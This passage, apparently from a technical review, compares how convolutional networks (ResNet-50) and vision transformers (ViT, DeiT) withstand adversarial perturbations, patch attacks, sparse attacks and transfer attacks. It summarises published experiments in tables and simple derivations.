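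| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet variant, usual stem | 79.7% | 50.1 |
| ResNet variant, 4-pixel patches | 79.6% | 51.2 |
| ResNet variant, 8-pixel patches | 79.9% | 47.6 |
| ResNet variant, 16-pixel patches | 78.5% | 44.3 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 |

With 16-pixel patches, the convolutional network closed most of the gap to DeiT-S, but its clean accuracy fell by about one point. The other three variants also improved. These results are good evidence that a patch stem makes a network more robust to image corruption. But the team did not test adversarial attacks, and a change that helps with corruption can make a network easier to attack. ImageNet-21k pre-training had this effect on ViT-B/16 in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

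It is also unclear how a patch stem would protect a network. The projection in ViT-B/16 turns each patch's 768 pixel values into 768 new numbers, so its size does not force it to discard fine detail. If ViT-B/16 uses less of that detail than ResNet-50, it must have learned this in training.

### Strided downsampling and aliasing

A layer that keeps every second value can represent only patterns that take at least four of the original positions to repeat. Finer patterns don't disappear. They turn into coarser ones, an effect that engineers call aliasing. Suppose a perturbation changes a row of pixels by these numbers of grey levels:

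+4, −4, +4, −4, +4, −4

Keeping every second value turns the finest possible pattern into +4, +4, +4, which can't be distinguished in later layers from a uniform increase in brightness. Blurring first prevents this. A filter with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns each interior +4 into (−4 + 8 − 4)/4 = 0.

The learned filters in ResNet-50's strided layers may remove some of these patterns before they alias. The 2015 design is the most prone to aliasing because its strided 1×1 convolutions can't blur their input.

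*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* added blurring to ResNet-50's downsampling steps, except the first convolution, where it would have required too much computation. With the strongest filter, the retrained network gave the same class to two shifted crops of an image 91.31% of the time, up from 89.20%. Doubling the number of layers, by comparison, gained only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04% and lowered the error rate on images with added Gaussian noise from 68.7% to 64.3%. The other networks in the study also became more consistent, so aliasing very probably causes part of the sensitivity to shifts.

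It is less certain whether aliasing also helps gradient attacks. The paper tested only an attacker that could shift the image but not change its pixels, against a VGG network on CIFAR-10. Blurring made that network more robust. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) reports that this kind of blur reduces aliasing but doesn't fully remove it. ViT-B/16 also lacks this protection, because its patch projection moves 16 pixels at a time without a fixed blur, so aliasing alone can't explain why high-frequency perturbations harm convolutional networks more.

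### Batch normalisation

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different kinds of normalisation and with none. They attacked each version with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, which is about a sixth of a grey level per colour value if spread evenly.

| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
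|---|---|---|
| None | 71.60% | 28.00% |
| Batch | 76.54% | 19.50% |
| Group | 74.69% | 20.34% |
| Layer | 71.08% | 17.38% |
| Instance (each channel of each image separately) | 67.97% | 13.65% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by five points and lowered robust accuracy by more than eight. Layer normalisation lowered robust accuracy by over ten points without raising clean accuracy, which suggests that the loss of robustness is not just a trade-off for higher clean accuracy. Because the team changed only the normalisation, the experiment is good evidence that normalisation caused the loss. However, ResNet-50 is still vulnerable without it. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, robust accuracy was 2.17% without batch normalisation and 0.53% with it.

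Benz and colleagues think normalisation helps a network learn fragile features. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only fragile features indicated the label. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 passes through the data, while one without it stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing.

In a second test, the robust features of each image indicated one class and the fragile features another. The network with batch normalisation relied on the robust features at first, with about 80% accuracy, and later switched mostly to the fragile ones. The network without batch normalisation relied on the robust features throughout.

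The team also measured how similar the loss gradient at an image is to the gradient at a slightly altered copy. Batch normalisation lowered this similarity. PGD has more difficulty finding adversarial images when the gradient changes quickly, so a failure of PGD is unlikely to explain the results in the table. The network's width, depth and residual connections (which some transfer attacks exploit) had little effect on the similarity by the end of training. Batch normalisation had no effect on it when the team used adversarial training.

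These results probably don't explain why ViT-B/16 resists small perturbations better than ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 contains 25 layer normalisations, and in ResNet-50 layer normalisation did at least as much harm as batch normalisation. Layer normalisation may behave differently inside a transformer, but Benz and colleagues did not test this.

### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

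‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If a classifier's scores have a small K, a small perturbation can't change them by much, which gives a guarantee against attacks.

Each layer of a plain convolutional network can stretch a distance by at most some factor, and multiplying these factors gives an upper limit on K. The limit is finite but usually far too high to be useful. If each of 50 layers could at most double a distance, the limit would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

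Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers, with each token serving as its own query, key and value. The output for token i is then

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij = exp(x_i x_j) / Σ_m exp(x_i x_m)

If x_i = 0, all the products are 0, so each of the N tokens receives a weight of 1/N. The derivative at this point is

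∂f_i/∂x_i = 1/N + Var(x_1, …, x_N)

If three tokens have values 0, s and −s, their variance is 2s²/3. The derivative for the first token is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100. With s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67, because it shifts attention from the −10 token to the 10 token. The derivative grows without limit as s increases, so no single bound K holds for all inputs.

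Attention multiplies tokens together to get its scores, so large tokens produce much larger scores. This multiplication causes the problem, not the softmax function. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proved that softmax's output never changes by more than half as much as its input.

In a real ViT-B, tokens are bounded because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and layer normalisation rescales each token before every attention layer. Before layer normalisation applies its learned scale γ and shift β, a rescaled token has an ℓ2 length of at most √768, or about 28. Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) concludes that the lack of a global constant isn't a significant limitation in practice. The proof therefore doesn't show that ViT-B is easier to fool than ResNet-50, and it is consistent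 with attack results in which ViT-B does better.

The proof matters more for robustness guarantees. A finite constant can still be very large, and the known limits for attention grow with the number of tokens and the size of the input, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) say that finding tight limits for transformers is a significant challenge. They obtained guarantees with a network that shifts features between positions instead of computing attention.

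### When attention is most sensitive

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a limit that depends on the attention weights themselves. If p₁ and p₂ are a token's largest and second-largest attention weights, the sensitivity of its softmax step is at most

p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

A token's attention is most sensitive when it is split equally between two other tokens, which gives a sensitivity of 0.5. It is least sensitive when one token dominates (0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01) or when all 197 tokens get equal weight (0.005).

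The team tested whether this affects robustness by adding a penalty on sensitive attention patterns while training ViT-B on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The setting k controls the penalty's form.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.00% | 70.12% | 15.13% | 6.86% |
| With penalty, k = 30 | 97.07% | 68.67% | 20.67% | 10.62% |
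| With penalty, k = 70 | 96.37% | 66.34% | 18.55% | 11.95% |

The penalty raised robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack by three to six points, so the distribution of attention seems to affect robustness. But the effect is small, and accuracy under FGSM fell. Yudin and colleagues used only four steps of PGD and ten of AutoAttack, and longer attacks would probably lower all these figures. On CIFAR-100, the best version raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 2.10% to 3.62%, averaged over three training runs. An attacker who can rewrite a whole image patch may exploit attention more directly by drawing it to that patch.

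### Perturbations that follow the patch grid

When Bhojanapalli and colleagues displayed PGD perturbations as pictures, those for ViTs lined up with the borders of the image patches. Those for ResNets had no such structure. The patch projection explains the difference. Write x_p for the pixels of patch p and z_p for its token. Because z_p is x_p E plus a position embedding, the gradient that an attacker follows is

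∇_{x_p} L = (∇_{z_p} L) Eᵀ

In ViT-B, each patch's gradient is a mixture of the same 768 learned filters, and the mixture can change abruptly from one patch to the next. Patches don't overlap, so nothing smooths the gradient at their borders. In ResNet-50's first layer, each pixel away from the image edge lies under 9 to 16 overlapping filter positions, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions.

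ViT-B splits each image into a grid of patches, so the perturbations used to attack it have a grid pattern that makes them look different from those for a ResNet. The pattern doesn't show that the grid makes ViT-B easier or harder to fool.

### Shifts and rotations

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested an attacker who can shift and rotate an image but not edit its pixels. They combined nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts of up to 16 pixels each way with 31 rotations of up to 30 degrees, and filled the empty areas with black. This gives 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 versions of each image, and the attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any of them.

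The attack lowered the accuracy of both families. ViTs with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of similar size, but ViTs with 32-pixel patches did much worse. This is probably because a convolution applies the same filter at every position, while a patch projection has separate weights for each pixel in the patch. A ViT therefore has to learn to recognise an object part at every offset within a patch. A 16-pixel patch has 256 possible offsets and a 32-pixel patch has 1,024, but both versions of ViT-B represent each patch with 768 numbers.

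The evidence that patch size has an effect is fairly strong, since the test compares ViTs from the same developers. But larger patches also mean fewer tokens and less computation, so the test doesn't show that the offsets themselves cause the failures.

Larger patches seem to matter much less when the attacker changes pixel values. Shao and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 checkpoints, both trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. On clean images, ViT-B/16 was 76.7% accurate and ViT-B/32 was 63.8% accurate. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, their accuracy fell to 59.8% and 48.9%, so they kept similar shares of their clean accuracy (78% and 77%).

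## What happens when only a few patches or pixels are changed?

An attacker can make both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 misclassify almost every image by changing one 16-by-16-pixel square, if the attacker chooses the best position for it. At an average position, the square fools DeiT-S about twice as often as it fools a ResNet-50 trained the same way. Transformers tend to do better when the altered pixels are few and scattered, or when each pixel changes only a little, but differences in training may explain part of this advantage.

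### Unlimited change in a small area

A patch attack replaces part of the image outright. Write M for a grid with ones inside the chosen region and zeros elsewhere, and p for the new pixels:

x_adv = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Each value in p can be anything from 0 to 1, so the only limits are the size, number and position of the regions. A 16-by-16-pixel square covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels, or 0.5% of the image. The attacker can still use PGD, whose projection step only has to keep values between 0 and 1. This usually produces a visible block of coloured noise, so the attack models a sticker placed in a scene.

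A sparse attack can change pixels anywhere in the image, up to a fixed number called its ℓ0 budget. If the limit is 256 pixels, these could form one square block, so the best sparse attack is at least as strong as the best attack restricted to such a block. In *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021), ResNet-50's accuracy was 19.9% when the 256 pixels formed one block and 14.0% when they could be anywhere.

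### One square against two networks with the same training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet-50 with the exact recipe DeiT's developers used for DeiT-S. Clean accuracy was 78.8% for ResNet-50 and 79.9% for DeiT-S. To attack the models, they filled one or more squares of DeiT's patch grid with random noise, then adjusted it over 10,000 gradient steps to raise the loss. For comparison, they applied the 15 natural corruptions of ImageNet-C, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen image patches.

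The table gives the share of images misclassified, among those that both networks had classified correctly.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |
| 32 image patches with natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 image patches with natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
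| All 196 image patches with natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |

DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 to natural damage covering half the picture, but it failed twice as often under a single adversarial patch. A targeted attack, which tries to make the model predict a specific wrong class, succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. The same pattern held for the smaller models DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18.

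The two networks shared a training recipe and had similar accuracy and size, so architecture is the most likely cause of the gap. Each adversarial figure is an average over 19,600 attacked images, which is consistent with 100 photographs each attacked at all 196 positions. If so, the margin of error is wider than it would be for 19,600 different photographs, but probably not wide enough to explain a 31-point gap.

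### How one token captures attention

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how a transformer can turn a small change into a global one. The explanation is based on the dot products of queries and keys in self-attention, which determine how much each token takes from every other.

1. The adversarial patch covers image patch k, so the attacker controls the 768 pixel values behind token z_k.
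2. In each head h, the key for this token is z_k W_K,h. The attacker wants it to have a large dot product with every query at once.
3. This is feasible when the queries lie close together, because one direction then raises all the dot products. If q̄_h is the average query in head h, the attacker needs a large value of z_k · (W_K,h q̄_h).
4. Softmax turns a high score into a weight A_ik close to 1 for every token i.
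5. Each token's output in that head is then almost entirely the value vector of the adversarial token, v_k. This includes the class token, from which the network computes its answer.
6. The residual connection adds this output to every token, so the later layers receive 197 altered tokens instead of one.

To capture all 12 heads in a single layer, an attacker must satisfy 12 such conditions. The attacker can adjust 768 pixel values, which is more than enough in principle, but the limits on those values and the layer normalisation before each attention layer restrict how much effect the changes can have.

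A simple calculation shows how abruptly softmax responds. Suppose the other 196 keys all have a score of 0 for some query, and the adversarial key has a score of s after division by √d. Its weight is exp(s) / (exp(s) + 196):

| Score of the adversarial key | Its attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

In a simulation, Lovisotto and colleagues found that capture needs a smaller change when the weights are larger, the vectors have more dimensions, and the inputs lie further from zero on average. Training seems to produce at least the larger weights. In layer 1, the combined query and key matrices could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training, compared with 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

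They also argue that ordinary gradient attacks underuse this weakness. The gradient through self-attention has two parts, one through the attention weights and one through the values. On the natural image they examined, the first part was typically about 20 times smaller, so PGD mostly changes what the token contributes rather than how much attention it gets. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds an objective that directly raises the dot products before softmax. With a patch covering 0.5% of the image, it could lower a ViT's robust accuracy to 0%.

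### Why a convolution spreads the change more slowly

In ResNet-50, a changed pixel at first affects only nearby positions. The next table shows how far the effect of changing a 16-pixel square near the centre of the image can spread, based on the receptive fields of the 2015 design.

| Point in ResNet-50 | Positions that the square can affect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After the stem | up to 7×7 of 56×56 | 1.6% |
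| After stage 1 | up to 13×13 of 56×56 | 5.4% |
| After stage 2 | up to 15×15 of 28×28 | 29% |
| After stage 3 | all 14×14 | 100% |

After seven of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, at the end of stage 2, more than two-thirds of the positions are still unaffected by the square. In ViT-B, the square can affect all 197 tokens after one layer. ResNet-50 also uses the same filter weights for every image, so the square cannot make the network ignore the rest of the picture. It can still determine the predicted class by producing a strong response at a few positions.

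The square's position matters in the way we would expect from this account. Gu and colleagues found that squares near the centre fooled ResNets most often, even when the main object was in a corner of the photograph, but that squares fooled DeiT about equally often in every position.

But slow spreading is probably not the main reason for ResNet-50's advantage. MLP-Mixer also connects all image patches in every layer, but with fixed weights, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, almost the same rate as ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer that computes attention only within local windows, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks. The weakness therefore seems to require both connections across the whole image and weights that depend on the image.

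*Corrupting Attention* (2026), which studies object detectors, is consistent with this. It notes that one token cannot capture every query in deformable attention, because each query uses only a few sampled keys. Attackers have got around this too, by using one adversarial patch to redirect the sampling towards a second patch.

The direct measurements of capture are weaker than the architecture comparisons. Gu and colleagues computed the gradient at every pixel of the attacked images. The largest gradient fell inside the adversarial patch 8.3% of the time for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. So DeiT-S was unusually sensitive to the patch, but in over 90% of cases the pixel it was most sensitive to lay elsewhere.

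### When the adversarial patch is off the grid

A square that does not line up with ViT's grid covers parts of up to four image patches but none of them completely. When Gu and colleagues placed the square at random, its success rate against DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above ResNet-50's 30.6%.

Moving a finished adversarial patch is a harder test because the attacker cannot adjust its pixels afterwards. On DeiT-S, the success rate was 0.3% after a one-pixel shift and 8.4% after a 16-pixel shift, which lines the adversarial patch up with the next image patch. On ResNet-50, both shifts reduced the success rate to 0.3% or less.

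Alignment matters much less to an attacker who can search for a good position. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tried all 196 aligned positions and 169 positions centred on the grid's crossing points. They ran 20 steps of APGD at each position, then 480 more at the most promising fifth of them. Their loss was the margin between the true class's score and the highest score of any wrong class, rather than cross-entropy.

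With a single 16-pixel square, robust accuracy was 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. DeiT-S also fell to 0.0% when the attack used only squares that were not aligned with the patch grid, although these reached lower loss values than aligned squares. XCiT-S, a transformer-like network that includes convolutions, kept 4.1%, so transformers were not always weaker than ResNet-50 in this test.

The same paper weakens the case for attacks designed around attention. Lovisotto and colleagues had reported 13.1% robust accuracy for DeiT-B with a square fixed in the top left corner, and Croce and Hein reduced this to 0% with their general-purpose attack. Such an attack may still capture the model's attention, but the attacker does not have to design it to do so.

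An attacker can't line up a physical sticker with a camera's pixels. Mingzhen Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, addressed this by training a generator network to produce the adversarial patch instead of optimising its pixels directly. The patch could push a vision transformer towards a chosen class from any position, and worked in physical tests.

### Smoothing the attention weights

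If one token does harm by taking nearly all the attention, a defender can make the weights more even. Gu and colleagues divide every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax. With Z_ij for the usual scaled dot product, the new weights are

A_ij = exp(Z_ij / T) / Σ_m exp(Z_im / T)

In the example above, an adversarial key with a score of 8 receives 94% of the attention, but with T = 2 this falls to 22%. The attacker would then need to raise the score to 16 to get back to 94%.

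Smoothing made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches at the temperatures tested, and it rarely reduced clean accuracy. It also helped LeViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, but did little for Swin, whose local attention already limits what one token can capture. These results support attention capture as a cause of the weakness, but they don't show that smoothing is a strong defence. An attacker can still change the adversarial token's value vector or raise its attention score, within the limits of the network.

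*PatchGuard* (2025), a study of anomaly detection, gives a related mathematical argument that attention is easier to attack when each token draws on few others. On medical scans, its ViT-Base model was less vulnerable for groups of images on which attention spread more widely, though some other property of those images could explain the correlation.

### Patch-Fool: how dense and how strong?

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks the square whose token receives the most total attention in layer 5 of a ViT. It changes the pixels in that square to raise both the classification loss and the attention the token receives. If the gradients for these two goals conflict, the attack removes the conflicting part. For ResNets, it chooses the square from the size of the gradient at each pixel.

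The paper reports that when one square is attacked, DeiT-S's robust accuracy is 16.31 percentage points lower than ResNet-50's. Its detailed results show a slightly larger gap, with 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Much of the damage comes from the ordinary classification loss. On DeiT-B, adding the attention goal to that loss lowered robust accuracy only from 22.1% to 19.0%.

Fu and colleagues then limited how many pixel values the attack could change. The table gives robust accuracy on 2,500 images. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B/16.

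| Share of the image changed | Where | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | inside one image patch | 69.0% | 73.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.05% | anywhere | 68.4% | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.4% | inside one image patch | 16.6% | 32.1% | 26.5% |
| 0.4% | anywhere | 6.8% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | one whole image patch | 6.3% | 22.1% | 24.0% |

When the attack changes 0.05% of the image, about a tenth of one patch, both transformers do better than ResNet-50. DeiT-S falls behind when the change fills most of a single patch, but leads again when the same amount of change can spread across the image. This fits the attention-capture account, because an attacker who controls only a tenth of a patch has much less influence over that patch's key.

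DeiT-B leads ResNet-50 except when the attacker controls the whole square, where it trails by two points. The large deficit of DeiT-S therefore may not apply to ViT-B. The gap was wider when two whole squares were attacked, with DeiT-B at 1.3% and ResNet-50 at 6.7%.

The sparse attack did not always find the best pixels to change. With 0.05% of the image changed, ResNet-50 kept 38.5% accuracy when the changes had to lie in 32 image patches, but 49.2% when they could lie anywhere. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes as the restricted one, so a better search would lower some of these figures.

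The strength of the change had a similar effect on the ranking. When no value in the square could change by more than 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255, ResNet-50 did better, keeping 24.6% compared with 14.5% for DeiT-S.

However, these networks were public checkpoints that had been trained differently. Gu and colleagues also tested a limit of 8/255 on their matched pair, and one square fooled DeiT-S slightly more often than ResNet-50 (4.1% against 2.9%). With a 32-by-32-pixel square, the rates were 38.7% and 20.9%. The transformer's lead under weak changes in the Patch-Fool tests may therefore come from its training.

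### The texture-patch test and the effect of CutMix

Bai and colleagues used a different attack, the Texture Patch Attack, on their DeiT-S and ResNet-50. It pastes pieces from a prepared dictionary of textures into the image and searches for a combination that changes the prediction. They allowed four pieces covering up to 10% of the image, about 20 times the area of one ViT patch.

DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, reversing their ranking in the white-box tests. The team suspected that augmentation was responsible, so they retrained ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's augmentations.

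| ResNet-50's augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| RandAugment (random distortions) | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| Mixup (blends of two images) | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| CutMix and RandAugment | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| All three | 76.4% | 48.6% |

CutMix alone added 29.4 points while hardly affecting clean accuracy. It trains the network on composite images, so the network has already seen many pictures with foreign material in them. With CutMix and RandAugment, ResNet-50 overtook DeiT-S, and it stayed 5.6 points ahead when the attack could use ten patches instead of four.

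### Why the studies disagree

The next table gives the main comparisons of DeiT-S with ResNet-50. The figures from Gu and colleagues cover only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, so their absolute values are not directly comparable with those of the other figures.

| Study | Area and position | Type of attack | ResNet-50's training | DeiT-S still correct | ResNet-50 still correct |
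|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 0.5%, average over positions | white-box | same as DeiT-S | 38.5% | 69.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.5%, position chosen from attention or gradients | white-box | public checkpoint | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| Croce and Hein | 0.5%, worst of 365 positions | white-box | public checkpoint | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Bai and colleagues | up to 10%, position searched | textures | basic augmentation | 47.7% | 19.7% |
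| Bai and colleagues | up to 10%, position searched | textures | CutMix and RandAugment | 47.7% | 52.4% |

Differences in how ResNet-50 was trained account for much of the conflict. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than DeiT-S in the matched white-box test, where it had the full DeiT recipe, including CutMix, and in the texture test once it had CutMix and RandAugment. DeiT-S was harder to fool only in the comparison where it had strong augmentation and ResNet-50 had none.

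Four adversarial patches covering 2% of the image fooled DeiT-S every time in the white-box test, but textures covering up to 10% left almost half of its predictions correct. A texture from a fixed dictionary is unlikely to contain the precise pattern that captures the model's attention. The texture test is probably closer to natural corruption, which DeiT-S handles well.

The white-box figures range widely because they account for the sticker's position differently. Some are averages over positions, which represent a sticker placed at random, while others use the worst of 365 positions, which represents an attacker who can examine the exact photograph and choose where to put the sticker. ResNet-50 resists the attack at most positions but almost always fails at one or more, so it does much better on average than in the worst case.

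### A few pixels, or a small total change

Results on sparse attacks also conflict. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* found transformers less robust than ResNets when the attacker could change 256 scattered pixels, while Fu and colleagues found the reverse. Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that plain ViTs resist few-pixel attacks better. However, they generated only 100 adversarial examples with an older attack, and their clearest contrast was between plain ViTs and hybrids with convolutional layers.

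An ℓ1 budget limits the total change rather than the number of pixels changed. Shirian and colleagues used a budget of 20 in their October 2026 study, which is enough to turn 20 colour values from 0 to 1 or to change 1,275 values by 4/255 each. A full adversarial patch that changes 768 values by an average of 0.25 would need a budget of 192.

The three attacks had these success rates on PyTorch's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16:

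| ℓ1 attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| SLIDE | 86.3% | 71.1% |
| FMN | 89.7% | 76.0% |

ViT-B/16 was harder to fool with all three attacks, but the APGD results overstate the difference. When the researchers also forbade any single value from changing by more than 32/255, APGD's success rate on ViT-B/16 rose to 78.8%. The original attack was allowed to use those perturbations too, so it had failed to find them. The gap between this higher figure and the best result for ResNet-50 in the table is 11 percentage points, instead of 26. More thorough attacks on both networks could shrink or widen the gap.

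The attacks could succeed without large changes to a few pixels. On ResNet-50, limiting the change in each value to 4/255 reduced APGD's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. With this limit, a typical successful perturbation spread its total change over the equivalent of about 1,770 values, compared with 215 for an unrestricted perturbation of the same ℓ1 size. The ViT's advantage under such diffuse changes agrees with the Patch-Fool results, though the two PyTorch networks also differ in how they were trained.

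### Patch attacks without the weights

The standard ResNet-50 and ViT-B are almost equally vulnerable to recent query-based patch attacks. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) attacks an image by drawing thin coloured bars on it. It tries bars with random positions, angles and colours, keeps those that most reduce the score of the original class, and later tries to replace each bar with a better one. The table gives success rates with about 1% of the image covered and up to 10,000 queries.

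| Query-based attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| STROKE (thin bars) | 92.8% | 95.8% |
| IMPACT (several irregular patches) | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Patch-RS (one square) | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| Texture Patch Attack | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The networks differ by at most three points, which is about the margin of error for a single rate measured on 500 images. Gupta and colleagues took the figures for the other three attacks from an earlier paper, so the networks are easier to compare than the attacks. The bars may cover more than 1% of some images, because the method stops adding them when average coverage across all images reaches the limit.

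The two networks differ more under targeted attacks, but which one is easier to fool depends on the attack. STROKE reached the chosen class on 69.6% of images for ViT-B/16 and 31.8% for ResNet-50, while IMPACT reached it on 30.6% for ViT-B/16 and 38.4% for ResNet-50.

Attack success rates can also differ more between two ViT-B/16 checkpoints than between the two architectures here. *Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of realistic-looking adversarial patches, reports success rates of 66.4% on one public ViT-B/16 and 40.0% on another with different pre-training.

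### Defences that find or cover the patch

An adversarial patch covers a limited area, so a defender can try to remove it. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) isolates suspicious tokens and applies random transformations to them. Randomised defences like this need to be tested against attackers who know how they work and average over the randomness.

Masking can instead guarantee that an attack is detected. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers any square of a given size, then classifies the image once with each mask. Suppose every masked version of a clean photograph gets the correct label. If an attacker adds a square of that size, the mask that covers it produces the same input as before, so the label for that version is still correct. If the square makes the network mislabel the unmasked image, the two labels differ, which triggers an alarm.

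*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) measured how often such guarantees hold on ImageNet for a 32-pixel square, which covers 2% of the image. Three older methods certified correct predictions for 64.9% of images with a ViT and 55.9% with a ResNet. The paper's method, HiCert, reached 70.1% with the ViT and 73.6% with the ResNet at one setting of a threshold that trades guarantees against false alarms. Which architecture does better therefore depends on the defence as well as the attack.

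Many of the leading certified defences use ViT as the base model, and *MRCert* (2026) uses it for that reason. *CertMask* (2025) tests both ViT-B/16 and a pre-activation ResNet-50 against squares covering 1% to 3% of the image. Masking probably suits ViT because the model can classify an image from the patches that remain, which also helps it cope with natural corruption. The guarantees hold only for the number and size of squares that the defender planned for.

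## Do attacks made on one model fool the other?

Attacks made on ResNet-50 can fool a ViT, and vice versa, but success rates range from almost zero to about 90%, depending on the method and how much it may change each pixel. A perturbation of at most one grey level per pixel, computed on one network, hardly affects the other. At 16 grey levels, a basic attack on ResNet-50 fools a ViT on about 15% of images, and the best attack in a 2026 benchmark does so on 91%.

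Transfer matters because companies often keep the weights of their image classifiers private. An attacker can instead download a public network (usually ResNet-50, because most published results use it), run a white-box attack on it, and submit only the finished image to the company's classifier. The company then has no series of trial queries to notice.

### One grey level: almost no transfer

Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed PGD perturbations of 1/255 on ViTs and BiT ResNets, all pre-trained on JFT-300M, and tested each perturbation on a network from the other family. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

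| Pair of networks | ViT's perturbations, tested on the ResNet | ResNet's perturbations, tested on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50, three times as wide | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101, three times as wide | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152, four times as wide | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The same attack lowered ViT-B/16's own accuracy by about 80 points. In all four pairs, the ResNet lost more accuracy than the ViT, but these losses are tiny. A loss of 0.4 points is four images in 1,000.

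A simple calculation shows why the budget matters so much. Suppose the attacker takes one FGSM step on the surrogate, and the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, with a gradient of magnitude m at each of the n colour values. If the two networks' gradients have the same sign at a share a of the values, the target's loss rises by

ε · m · n · (2a − 1)

Let a be the fraction of input values where the gradient used for the attack has the same sign as the target model's gradient. A white-box attack has a = 1, while agreement by pure chance gives a = 0.5 and no rise in the loss. If the signs agree at 51% of the values, the loss rises a fiftieth as much as in a white-box attack. A transfer attack at 16/255 then has the effect of a white-box attack at about a third of a grey level, which is enough to change many predictions. At 1/255, the equivalent is a fiftieth of a grey level.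 These figures are only a rough guide because real gradients change over 16 grey levels.

### Sixteen grey levels: transfer within and between families

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) found much more transfer with a budget of 0.062, or nearly 16 grey levels. For each pair of networks, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly, then attacked one network with FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack transferred best.

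| Attack computed on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |

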